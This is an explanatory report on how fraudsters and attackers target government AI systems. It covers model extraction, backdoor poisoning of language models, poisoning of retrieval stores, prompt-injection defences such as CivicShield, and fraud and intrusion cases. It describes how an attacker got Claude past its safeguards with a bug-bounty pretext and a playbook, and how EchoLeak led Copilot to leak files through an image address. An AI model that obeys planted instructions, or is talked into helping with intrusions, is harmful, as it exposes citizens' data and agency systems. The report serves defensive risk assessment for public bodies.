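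One kind of explanation ranks the fields that mattered most. In this experiment, using the ranking to choose which fields to vary was, on average, no better for copying the model than choosing them at random. This is reassuring for agencies that give similar information in refusal letters by naming the decisive field, though such a letter may still help someone get a particular claim through.

Another kind of explanation also gives ranges, such as an income between £8,000 and £14,000. Knowing the boundaries of these ranges raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. The standard software takes the boundaries from the spread of ordinary records, not from the model, so an attacker with some similar records can estimate them even if they are withheld.

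Cutpurse, the attack the researchers built on this finding, does not request explanations. On datasets with continuous numbers, its copies were 16.3 points more faithful than an earlier attack's when that attack had no access to the ranges, and 7 points more faithful when it did. On datasets with only categories, Cutpurse did 2.5 points worse than the earlier attack. Claim forms contain many categories, such as household type and tenancy, so Cutpurse's advantage might be smaller there.

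This attacker also saw probabilities, so a claimant who learns only whether a claim passed would have much less to work with.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* comes closest to a government setting. One of its datasets, COMPAS, comes from an investigation into software that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. But the researchers copied models they had trained themselves, not the software used on defendants. Their attack also requires the target to repeatedly provide the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses. Magara and colleagues point out that real explanation services rarely offer this, and a benefits office has no reason to.

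### Poisoning what a language model learns

Language models learn from text that anyone can write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came just before random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

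Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, a figure from one previous study, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length. In fact, 250 were enough, and they made up 0.00016% of the model's training text.

A fraudster would have little use for making a model produce gibberish, and staff would notice it quickly. The researchers' tests of fine-tuning are more relevant to public bodies. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples in which it complied when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

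An agency that fine-tuned a model on old case files would be open to the same kind of attack from anyone who could write to those files. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) calls fine-tuning "arguably more accessible" to attackers than the original training. Souly and colleagues are more cautious, noting that there has been less research on whether such attacks are feasible in practice. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

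At least one person has poisoned a language model's training data outside a laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from, and this text later let users bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size. That may be right, but it extrapolates from models with at most 13 billion parameters.

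None of the studies cited here planted a backdoor that approves a false claim, or poisoned a fraud-scoring model. The lack of poisoning experiments is a serious gap, because DWP retrains its advances model on past outcomes, which claimants have some influence over.

### Poisoning what a chatbot looks up

A chatbot that searches a store of documents before answering can be misled without any tampering with the model. In Sui, Yuan and colleagues' *CtrlRAG* (2025), the attacker plants false documents in the store, watches which passages the chatbot cites, and rewords the documents until they rank highly. The attack doesn't require access to the system's internals, but it does require a way to add text to the store and a chatbot that shows its sources.

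The attack succeeded up to 90% of the time against commercial models such as GPT-4o when the attacker planted five documents for each targeted question in a store of millions. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot gave a false answer or an emotionally negative one, depending on the attacker's aim. A fraudster would need only five documents to mislead people about one deadline, but corrupting the answers to 1,000 questions about benefits would take about 5,000, which someone would be more likely to notice.

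The defences involved a trade-off between stopping attacks and answering correctly. Retrieving more documents, so that honest ones outnumber the planted ones, cut the attack success rate to 40% at best. Filtering documents against what the model already knew cut it to 12%, but the system answered only 76.7% of questions correctly. The paper's own defence, which adjusts the number of documents according to how confident the model is with and without them, blocked 78% of attacks and kept accuracy at 95.5%.

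If these accuracy figures apply to questions that nobody has attacked, the strict filter is a poor choice for most services. Compared with the researchers' defence, it stops about 10 more attacks per 100 but causes about 19 more wrong answers per 100 ordinary questions. It would produce fewer errors overall only if attackers targeted more than about two-thirds of all questions.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposal for defending government chatbots, cites a related attack called BadRAG, in which ten hostile passages, 0.04% of the store, were enough to make the system retrieve hostile text 98.2% of the time. The chatbot may still ignore the text it retrieves. *RIPRAG* (2025) notes that most such attacks use information from inside the retrieval system, which outsiders usually can't see, and that research on attacks without it is limited.

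Planting documents would be hard with GOV.UK Chat, which searches only official guidance, but easy with a council chatbot that also searched residents' comments or uploaded reports.

### Prompt injection and agents that process cases

None of the studies cited here tested prompt injection on an agent that processes benefit claims or permits. The closest evidence comes from general assistants, and Patil summarises much of it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich attacked 12 recent defences for language models, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. In another study, attacks adapted to eight defences for agents succeeded more than half the time.

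Some defences did much better. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, held the attack success rate to 4.4%. LlamaFirewall cut successful prompt injections by more than 90% on a test of agents that read hostile material while carrying out tasks. Patil warns that these results come from different tests and can't be ranked against one another. They also mostly concern models that have since been replaced.

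Attackers once used a similar method against databases, typing commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally clean separation because they read both as one stream of text.

Success rates in these tests usually measure how often the model did what the attacker wanted. The harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If a hidden instruction in a proof of address causes the Worcestershire agent to call the document valid, an employee can still refuse the bus pass. But if the same attack worked on an agent that issues certificates by itself, the applicant would receive the certificate before anyone checked the document.

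### CivicShield: a layered defence for government chatbots

Patil's design has seven layers, and Patil simulated four of them. Those four screen incoming text, filter each message by its meaning, track how risky a conversation has become, and detect unusual behaviour. The other three, which exist only as designs, control access, compare answers from several models, and pass difficult cases to people.

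The simulation covered 716 attacks and 720 harmless conversations or requests. Some came from public test sets and Patil wrote others. The system could let a message through, answer it under extra monitoring, or block it.

| Test material | Number | Let through | Answered but monitored | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 716 | 27.1% | 43.6% | 29.3% |
| HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | 416 | 28.8% | 54.3% | 16.8% |
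| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | 100 | 53.0% | 45.0% | 2.0% |
| Patil's gradually escalating attacks | 40 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless conversations about government services | 150 | 86.0% | 0% | 14.0% |

Patil's headline detection rate of 72.9% counts both the attacks that the system blocked and those it answered under monitoring. Patil argues that this is the right figure because monitored messages go on to deeper layers. The simulation did not include those layers, so the tested system stopped 29.3% of attacks.

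The false alarm rate has a similar problem. Patil reports that the system blocked 2.9% of harmless material, just under the 3% target. All 21 false alarms came from the 150 conversations about government services, the kind the system is meant to handle, so the rate for those conversations is 14%. Patil deliberately put security-related language into 40% of them, so ordinary use might produce fewer false alarms. But the detector of unusual behaviour learned what was normal from these same 150 conversations, which should have made them easier for it to recognise.

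The meaning filter compares each message with 15 examples of hostile text, mostly about hacking. It detected all ten JailbreakBench requests about malware but only four of the ten about fraud and deception. A benefits agency would probably see more requests about fraud and deception than about malware.

Patil also sent 30 of the 194 undetected attacks to a small language model, which complied with 26 of them. From this, Patil estimates that 23.5% of all attacks would succeed from start to finish. The estimate assumes that the untested layers would stop every monitored attack. If those attacks also reached the model, and it complied at the same rate, about 61% of all attacks would succeed. The model has only 1.1 billion parameters and little safety training. A leading model would refuse far more often, so neither figure is a forecast for a real chatbot.

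The simulation gives some support to tracking risk over a whole conversation. This tracking caught all 70 of Patil's escalating or slowly drifting attacks, usually about halfway through. But Patil wrote both the attacks and the detector, and no attacker was able to study the system and adapt. The simulation also didn't include poisoned documents or agents with permission to act. An agency could reasonably use it as a list of defences to try, but not as evidence that the full system works.

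### Errors when nobody is attacking

CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark from Britain's Open Data Institute, tested 11 language models on 22,066 questions that citizens might ask. According to Patil, the models tried to answer nearly every question, even when they could not do so reliably. Their mistakes, which occurred without any attack, included wrong advice about who qualifies for welfare, what the law requires and when tax is due.

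Ordinary errors can outnumber successful attacks. Users asked GOV.UK Chat roughly 26,000 questions in its pilots. At 90% accuracy, about 2,600 of the answers would be inaccurate or incomplete, whereas no jailbreaking attempt in the pilots succeeded. A public body that tested only for attacks would miss most of the wrong answers that people receive.

The benchmark also shows why measuring an attack's effect requires knowing how often the chatbot is wrong without the attack. If a chatbot already gets a deadline wrong 10% of the time, and gets it wrong 15% of the time after someone plants a false document, the attack's effect is five percentage points, not 15. A model that seldom declines questions it can't answer is also an easier target, because it is more likely to answer when its sources disagree.

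### From the laboratory to a live service

Identity checks and links to outside records protect a scoring model only if the model relies on the fields they verify. The contrast between loans and online payments in FraudBench is the best evidence for this. An advances model that depended mainly on declared rent and household size would resemble the loan model, however carefully staff checked passports. The experiment also assumed that an attacker could not change the institution's own records. Corrupt officials and hackers who break into registers can change them, so the locked-field results are too optimistic where either is a serious threat.

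Limits on repeated attempts can make attacks expensive. Suppose a group used a new identity for each attempt and succeeded as often against a benefits model as Lunghi and colleagues did in 300 attempts on artificial data without control of the histories. At £570 per advance, it would take an average of about £137 per attempt against the random forest and £450 against the neural network, and would lose money if each identity cost more than that. The choice of model therefore affects how strong identity checks need to be.

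Rate limits are much less effective against planted text. A single uploaded document can carry a prompt injection, and an attacker refining a poisoned page can ask a chatbot questions that look like any other user's.

Many of the laboratory results overstate how well the attacks would work against an agency that also uses human review, because the researchers usually counted an attack as successful once it got past the software. If staff checked a random 2% of claims, a group that submitted 300 would face about six reviews, and one review could expose the whole series if the claims shared a bank account or a fake landlord.

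Human review offers weaker protection when the reviewer depends on the system under attack. A caseworker who reads only an agent's summary of a tenancy agreement may approve whatever a hidden instruction in the agreement made the agent write. DWP avoids one form of this dependence by not showing its employees the model's output.

Agencies could test their own models instead of relying on results from card payments. A team could take a copy of its model, hold fixed the fields that other records confirm, and try to get false but valid claims past it within the number of attempts the live service allows. Comparing the result with the model's ordinary miss rate would show how much an attacker gains.

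## Incident records: fraud, intrusions and surges in claims

Court files, breach reports and official statements are the best guide to what has happened outside the laboratory, but their level of detail varies widely. Judges have described some frauds down to the phone numbers. Agencies usually describe break-ins in a sentence or two, and the records contain almost nothing on attacks against models. The table sorts the events in this section by kind.

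| Kind of event | Well-documented public cases | Who documented them |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that passed an agency's checks | Many, including the two told here | Courts and prosecutors |
| Intrusion into the systems around a model | One AI-assisted case in detail, in Mexico, and many brief disclosures | Two security firms; some of the named victims deny it |
| Attack on the model itself | None on a fraud model; one on a tax authority's face recognition | Prosecutors, through the press |
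| Overload | 84 potential cases | Officials, who blame AI in 58 of them, and outside sources |

There is no confirmed public case of anyone evading or poisoning a machine-learning model that a government uses to detect fraud.

### A £53.9 million fraud

Between October 2016 and May 2021, a gang in north London made thousands of false claims for Universal Credit. Five people pleaded guilty and admitted fraudulent claims of £53.9 million, according to the BBC's *Hundreds of phones and bags of cash*.

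The judge explained the gang's method in Wood Green Crown Court's *R v Ali and others Sentencing Remarks* (2024). Its offices posed as advice firms for Bulgarian migrants. For each client, staff put together a pack of forged documents, such as a tenancy agreement, payslips and a doctor's letter, often with a phone or SIM card used only for that claim. Most claimants were real people who took a share of the money, and many lived in Bulgaria. They would have passed an identity check because they used their own identities. Other claims used hijacked identities, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Members of Britain’s biggest benefit fraud gang convicted*.

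The gang resubmitted claims that DWP refused, and DWP eventually granted most of them. This is the retry strategy from the theory, carried out by hand for four and a half years. Galina Nikolova, one of the two leaders, also told clients to appeal, saying that appeals always succeeded. If a forged payslip showed too much income to qualify, she said the figure had to be lowered. She didn't need to probe a hidden model to learn this, because the income rules are public.

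Patritsia Paneva, who worked for both leaders, made small transfers into other people's bank accounts to make them look active and generate statements for DWP. The bank recorded those transfers accurately, so the gang had created convincing third-party evidence at very little cost.

After the two leaders split up in 2018, Gyunesh Ali's business made more than 3,000 false claims that cost DWP about £25 million. That is roughly £8,000 a claim, or 14 times the average Universal Credit advance. At the 20% pass rate in the earlier retry calculation, a group earning this much per claim could pay up to £1,600 for each new identity before it lost money, compared with £114 for an advance. Continuing payments therefore need stronger protection than one-off loans, and checking only the first payment leaves most of the money exposed.

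The judge blamed a "woefully inadequate checking system" that missed repeated names, addresses and phone numbers. The gang gave the same landlord's phone number in about 500 claims. Nineteen claims shared one address but named 12 different landlords, all with the same phone number. More than 7,000 claims were opened from one office's internet address. An agency could find any of these patterns by comparing its own records, without machine learning. DWP recognised one claim as false and paid nothing on it. The landlord's number in that claim was also listed for six other supposed landlords, though the judge did not say whether this was how DWP recognised the fraud.

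The judge did not mention any AI model, and DWP's advances model came into use only after the arrests. The case is therefore little evidence of how well a risk score would have worked. A model that scored each claim separately might also have missed the fraud, because many of the packs looked plausible until someone compared them.

The pandemic helped the gang. The number of people on Universal Credit almost doubled to just under six million between March and June 2020, and DWP stopped face-to-face checks to cope. To get past those checks, the gang had been flying people to London to make claims, which was expensive. This is probably the clearest example of a surge in honest claims making fraud easier.

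There are two accounts of how the fraud was discovered, and both may be true. A prosecutor, Ben Reid, told the BBC that investigators had spotted repeating patterns in the applications. Bulgaria's interior minister credited his own officers, who had heard that people were buying property and spending lavishly with no legal income, according to BTA's *Interior Minister Stoyanov Distinguishes Ministry Officers for Detecting UK Benefits Fraud* (2024).

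Stoyan Stoyanov, Nikolova's partner, continued the fraud for four months after the arrests, and police found papers for one claimant to whom DWP had paid £17,143 since Stoyanov's first arrest. The five were jailed for between three and eight years, according to the BBC's *Gang jailed over £50m benefit fraud*. There was no suggestion that they knew how DWP processed its data, a point raised in the First-tier Tribunal case *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026).

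### Unemployment fraud in the United States

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of all such benefits paid.

Abidemi Rufai, a Nigerian state official, used stolen identities to take more than $350,000 from Washington State's unemployment agency. Federal prosecutors said that to evade automatic fraud detection, he filed the claims with variations of a single Gmail address, with the dots in different places. Gmail ignores dots, so every message reached the same inbox, but the state's system treated each variation as a separate address. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2022.

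The prosecutors described a way around a matching rule and did not say that he had fooled a trained model. An agency can fix this simply by removing the dots from Gmail addresses before it compares them.

Criminals also steal from people with honest claims by changing the bank account that receives the money. When someone changes the bank details on an account it is monitoring, the Social Security Administration now asks the Treasury whether the new account looks legitimate. Bracken (2026) reports in *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration* that Justin Marsico, a Treasury official, said this check had stopped tens of millions of dollars in fraud. His figure is a round number from the department that runs the check, so it deserves some caution. Still, the check addresses a kind of theft that a risk score on the original claim could not catch.

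The Treasury also runs Do Not Pay, a collection of data sources that agencies can consult before they pay someone. Only 4% of government programmes had fully signed up in 2025, but 99% had by October 2026.

### The intrusion in Mexico

The best-documented AI-assisted intrusion into government systems took place in Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. The Israeli company Gambit Security discovered it while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Its researchers found publicly accessible evidence, including the attacker's long conversations with Anthropic's model Claude (Claims Journal, 2026).

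The attacker told Claude that the work was part of a bug bounty, in which organisations pay people to find flaws in their systems. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that genuine bug hunters document what they do. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave it a detailed playbook, which got past the safeguards, although Claude still refused some later requests. The attacker exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities, and Claude Code, the version built for programming, ran about 75% of the remote commands, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*.

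Gambit's researchers counted 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations among the stolen data, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The first figure is larger than Mexico's population, so it presumably includes companies, dead people or duplicates.

Mexican authorities have confirmed very little. According to SC Media, the electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected, and the tax authority also dismissed the report. Gambit had a commercial interest, since it published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the attacker had bypassed Claude's safeguards. The evidence that someone used Claude to attack Mexican government networks is therefore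 strong, though it is weaker on exactly which records were taken from which agency.

The role of OpenAI's models is also disputed. Gambit said the attacker asked ChatGPT how to move through the networks and how likely detection was. OpenAI said its tools had refused to help. A second security firm examined more than 350 files from the attack and concluded that OpenAI's models had processed the collected data, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*.

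Dragos focused on the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The attacker broke into its office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial equipment, identified it as important without being told, and determined that a single password protected it. It read the manufacturer's manuals, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the equipment.

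The techniques were well known, but tools that would once have taken days or weeks to write took hours. One was 17,000 lines long. The attacker seems to have been kept out of a city's water controls only by failing to guess a single password, so Dragos advises utilities to watch for intruders inside the network as well as trying to keep them out.

Neither firm reported that the attacker had accessed a government AI model, but the stolen records could still undermine one. Benefits agencies use data such as tax and civil registry files for data matching, so a fraudster with a copy can write a claim that matches the official records. When Gambit published its findings, nobody knew what the attacker had done with the data, if anything.

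### More attacks in late 2026

By the end of 2026, AI-assisted break-ins had become so common that the American government issued a general warning. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). All of them involved tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

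The warning came during a few weeks in which the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the FBI and the CIA all reported breaches, though it isn't clear how many involved AI. Security companies told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. China-linked hackers using AI probably carried out some of the American breaches, according to a New York Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026). Britain also took some government services offline in late November after a "cyber incident" that Greig's publication, The Record, linked to DWP, but this isn't evidence that anyone attacked the department's advances model.

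CISA's view matches what Dragos found in Mexico. The tools let each hacker attack more organisations at once and try more ways in, but they do not change hackers' tactics. Canadian officials dealt with cases in which hackers went from choosing a target to having privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. An agency that reviews its access logs each morning might not discover such an attack until many hours after it had succeeded.

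Several organisations have announced a "first" in AI-driven cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had disrupted the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 targets. A year later, Google said Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated attack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). An Israeli firm made a similar claim about an attack on Taiwan's government (Tom's Hardware, *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*). These claims conflict unless each uses "first" in a different sense. Google's analysts also said that the automated tools leave noisy traces, which should help agencies that keep and review their logs to detect such attacks.

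### Attacks on the model itself

The closest public case to evasion of a government fraud model comes from China. In 2021, the South China Morning Post reported that, according to Shanghai prosecutors, two men had fooled the face-recognition system that the tax authority used to verify identities. The men bought high-quality photographs and personal details, then animated the photographs so that the faces nodded and blinked. They fed the videos to the system through a phone with a hijacked camera, then issued fake tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan ($76 million).

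The government model evaded in that case was a face-recognition system, which gives an immediate answer and can be retried with almost no effort. A benefits model gives slower and vaguer feedback, so success against face recognition is little evidence that a benefits model can be evaded.

There is no comparable government case of data poisoning or backdoors. The known examples, such as Microsoft's Tay and the planted text that DeepSeek R1 learned from, involved private companies' models. The most relevant prompt injection event is a demonstration.

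In June 2025, researchers at the Israeli company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. The attack needed one email, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. The email's instructions were written as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the user's internal files, followed the email's instructions and put sensitive text from the files into the web address of an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent that address, including the sensitive text, to the attacker through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted.

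In a benefits office, the email might come from someone posing as a landlord. When a caseworker later asks the assistant to summarise a tenancy dispute, it finds the email, reads the claimant's file and sends her new address to a violent former partner, while showing the caseworker an ordinary summary.

The last example, EchoLeak, is hypothetical. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customer had been harmed, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it to steal data. EchoLeak therefore doesn't count as an incident, though it proves that the attack was possible on a widely used product, which is more than most laboratory studies show.

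The fix closed one route, but the danger remains wherever an assistant can read messages from strangers, open private files and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the attack. For a benefits office, the easiest to remove is probably the ability to send data out, by preventing the assistant's answers from loading anything from outside.

### Flooding: 84 potential cases

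Overload has the most recorded cases and the weakest evidence of what caused them. Schmitz and colleagues searched for flooding in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts and tax. For each combination of country and area, a language model with web search suggested services that might be affected, producing 2,288 candidates. The researchers discarded 78 by hand. Language models then investigated each of the rest in up to five rounds and recommended which to keep. A human reviewer made the final decisions and agreed with the models 98% of the time, usually to reject a case.

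A service had to meet three conditions to enter the dataset:

- There was a specific and plausible way in which AI could make requests cheaper, such as by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
- Official statements or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation. Rising numbers were not enough by themselves.
- A government body or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

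Only 84 services in 11 countries met all three conditions, or about one candidate in 27. The third condition excluded the most candidates. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources, such as news outlets and professional journals, blamed it in the other 26.

The researchers found longer or more complicated requests in 76 cases, more requests in 50, and both in 42. In 87% of cases, they identified the cause as language models making legal-sounding text easy to produce. People still seemed to do the rest of the process themselves, and there was no sign yet of AI agents navigating government websites on their own.

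Of the 84 cases, 19 involved courts and legal services and nine involved benefits. Some of Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than a year earlier and largely blamed AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most of the people involved acted in good faith. But in Brazil, people applied for a temporary disability benefit using medical certificates forged with AI, so the same event was both flooding and fraud.

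The dataset can't prove that AI caused these surges in demand. It includes only cases that somebody had already blamed on AI, so counting them can't test whether AI was responsible. It also has no comparison group of services where people used AI just as much but demand stayed flat. Yearly figures exist for only 25 of the cases, and some of those started rising before ChatGPT came out in 2022. A new law, a recession or a better website could also have increased demand.

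Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require officials and journalists in many countries to have independently made the same mistake. This argument has some force, but the mistakes might not be independent. Officials in different countries read the same news about AI, and those with a backlog have a reason to blame something outside their control. A better test would compare two services in one agency, one that accepts free text and one that uses tick boxes, before and after chatbots became popular. If only the free-text service had a surge, AI would be a much more convincing explanation.

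The count is probably still too low, because an official can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but cannot tell when AI has filled in a form.

### Which services are most exposed

The researchers also built a risk matrix that plots the likelihood of flooding against the severity of the harm. It has 13 factors, summarised here in four groups.

| Part of the matrix | What raises the risk |
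|---|---|
| Likelihood: the AI tools | Agents are capable, and cheap for the public to use |
| Likelihood: the service | Agents can use the website; applying used to take a lot of effort; success is worth a lot |
| Severity: running the service | Staff and systems can't easily handle more work |
| Severity: what follows from a response | Budgets and entitlements are rigid; the law requires work on every request; budgets assume that many eligible people won't apply; each successful claim is expensive |

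Being difficult to use unintentionally protected many services. If an appeal took a weekend and some legal knowledge, most people with a weak case didn't bother, and neither did many with a strong one. AI removes that barrier for both groups, so the researchers think court claims and tax returns are most at risk in the near term. By the same reasoning, a disability benefit that requires long written answers and pays out for years is more exposed than a bus pass.

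DWP bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people claimed in the past. If AI helped the remaining eligible people to apply, the department could face a large bill it had not budgeted for, even if every claim were valid.

The matrix has no weights, and the researchers did not place their own 84 cases in it. Nobody has tested whether a high result predicts flooding, so an agency can use the matrix as a list of questions but not as a forecast.

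### Fees and limits, or more capacity

In 56% of the cases, governments responded to the surge, mostly in small ways. They can discourage requests or increase their capacity to handle them.

| Response | Cases | How fast it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, limits and other obstacles | 14 | Quickly, even during a surge | Keeps out people who are entitled to the service |
| Redesigning the service | 13, all minor changes | Years, for major changes | Needs money, new laws and cooperation between agencies |
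| Using AI to process requests | 21 | Varies | Legal limits, and dependence on suppliers |

Suppose a benefits office receives and can process 10,000 claims a month, and AI raises demand from that level by 33%, which is how much reports to the city of Boston rose after it introduced an app for requesting services. The backlog then grows by 3,300 claims a month and reaches nearly 20,000 in half a year, which is two months' work. A fee could stop the growth if it deterred a quarter of applicants, but it would mostly deter those with the least money, whom the benefit exists to help. Charging for a welfare application is also illegal in many places.

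Limits can be fairer if an agency targets them well. The Netherlands had a wave of objections to property valuations, many from firms that took a fee for each one. A narrow reform stopped these firms from collecting fees on certain requests and left homeowners free to object. In Japan, officials used internet addresses to block submissions to a public consultation. This method is quick but can also shut out an innocent person who shares a connection.

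A cap on requests per person is useful only if the agency knows who is applying, so Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services. Such a cap would have restricted the London gang's repeated attempts, but most of the gang's clients were real people, each of whom could still have made a first claim. Caps also do not limit length, because a 4,000-page letter counts as one request.

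Extra capacity avoids shutting people out but is hard to add during a surge. Governments in a quarter of the cases had turned to AI tools, for example to analyse comments on local planning or to spot forged medical certificates. These tools can create a new weakness, because any document they read could contain a prompt injection. If a tool can close cases, an attack is easier to hide during a surge.

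Schmitz and colleagues do not expect services to collapse. The harm so far has been moderate, and obstacles have helped contain earlier surges. They worry that governments will wait until a surge arrives and then choose obstacles because nothing else is fast enough. They recommend that agencies check now which services are exposed and which responses the law allows.

### What the records leave out

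Successful fraud looks like an ordinary paid claim, so public records consist mainly of frauds that were eventually detected. The £53.9 million case is the largest benefit fraud prosecuted in England and Wales, but Universal Credit lost £10.2 billion to fraud in the two pandemic years. Even if the gang had taken all its money in those two years, it would account for about 0.5% of the loss. Opportunists probably took most of the rest, but some could have gone to groups that escaped detection because they were more careful with their phone numbers.

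The known intrusions are skewed in a similar way. Gambit found the Mexican attack because evidence of it was publicly visible, and Google's analysts caught tools whose activity was conspicuous. A more careful attacker is less likely to be reported. Agencies also have good reasons to disclose little, since details could help the next attacker and embarrass the agency.

Other incentives push the numbers up. Security companies gain customers from alarming discoveries, and an agency that failed to install an update may prefer to blame an advanced AI. Reports confirmed by several parties with different interests, such as Anthropic's admission that an attacker had got past the company's safeguards, deserve more weight than a single company's announcement.

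Attacks on fraud models are the hardest to detect. A fraudulent claim designed to evade the model looks the same as an ordinary miss, and a poisoned model may seem to be getting less accurate with age. An agency would need a random control sample to notice the extra misses, and would then have to work out their cause.

The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose a government agency had a one in 20 chance of both detecting and disclosing any given attack on its fraud model. After 13 such attacks, there would still be about an even chance of no public record. After 58, the chance would be about 5%. If publication really is that rare, the lack of public cases makes hundreds of successful attacks unlikely but doesn't rule out a dozen.

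## Court cases: does publishing a fraud model help criminals?

Agencies may know about attacks on their fraud models that were never made public, and freedom of information cases can reveal some of what they know. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a public body for documents. If the body refuses, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act, and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. Fraud teams usually rely on section 31, which allows a refusal if release would, or would be likely to, harm the prevention or detection of crime. On appeal, the agency has to defend its prediction of harm, and the tribunal can read the withheld documents.

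### Hurfurt's request

In April 2022, Jake Hurfurt asked DWP for its data protection impact assessments on profiling, machine learning and AI in its fraud intelligence unit. Organisations write these assessments to identify the risks a project creates for the people whose data it uses. Hurfurt works for Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that argues in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that those people should be able to see how automation affects them.

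DWP held five assessments and refused to release any. DWP said the assessments described the data, the techniques, how staff interpret the model and the controls around it, and that this information would help a criminal understand its systems. In February 2023, after one of the Commissioner's caseworkers visited to view the documents, DWP released redacted versions. The Commissioner accepted the redactions and Hurfurt appealed. He agreed that some details, such as those on cyber security, should stay secret, but he had not seen the redacted text, so he could hardly argue about it in detail.

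The First-tier Tribunal heard the case over two days in May 2024, partly in private. In the private session, on the first afternoon, the Commissioner's barrister questioned DWP's former head of advanced analytics, Mr Boundy, about the redactions. Boundy agreed that risks to DWP's systems were different from risks to the people whose data it held. The next morning, DWP's barrister announced that the department had reconsidered and would release more. It disclosed its risk ratings from all five assessments and extra text from three, which it had withheld for two years. Most of the assessment covering the advances model is now public.

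The tribunal dismissed the appeal on 3 March 2026, almost four years after the request.

### How likely the harm must be

To rely on section 31, an agency must show that the harm it fears concerns the prevention or detection of crime, that there is a causal link between release and this harm, and that the harm is real and sufficiently likely. In *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal explained that the law recognises two levels of likelihood. Release "would" cause harm if harm is more likely than not, and "would be likely" to cause harm if the risk is real and significant, even if it is well below 50%. The Hurfurt ruling does not clearly distinguish the two levels at one point, but its findings do.

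| Withheld material | Would release help criminals? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security measures | It would | Attackers could avoid them |
| How each team works | It would | Criminals could avoid its methods |
| How and how often DWP shares data | It would | Criminals could target their efforts better |
| Names of staff | Likely | Criminals sometimes target DWP staff |
| Names of teams | Likely | Scam messages would look more convincing |
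| What each project covers, and when it began | Likely | Criminals could move to benefits that nobody is watching |
| Assessments of risk | Likely | Details could help when combined with other sources |

Even the lower level is enough for section 31 to apply. The tribunal must then order release unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

The evidence on the public record is thin. DWP produced press reports on two groups of convicted fraudsters: the gang behind the £53.9 million fraud and a group of seven who used stolen and hijacked identities. The tribunal saw no suggestion that either group had used DWP's data or knowledge of how DWP processed it. According to the tribunal's published summary of the private session, another DWP witness, Christine Caine, described criminals exchanging information for use in fraud, but she did not know whether any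 of it came from inside the department. Boundy knew of several cases in which DWP suspected outsiders of seeking information about its systems for criminal purposes.

The tribunal relied partly on common sense, reasoning that a thief will probably choose an area without security cameras. It also considered private evidence, including references to intelligence, which outsiders cannot assess because the summary only mentions it. The case for secrecy may therefore be stronger than it looks from the public record.

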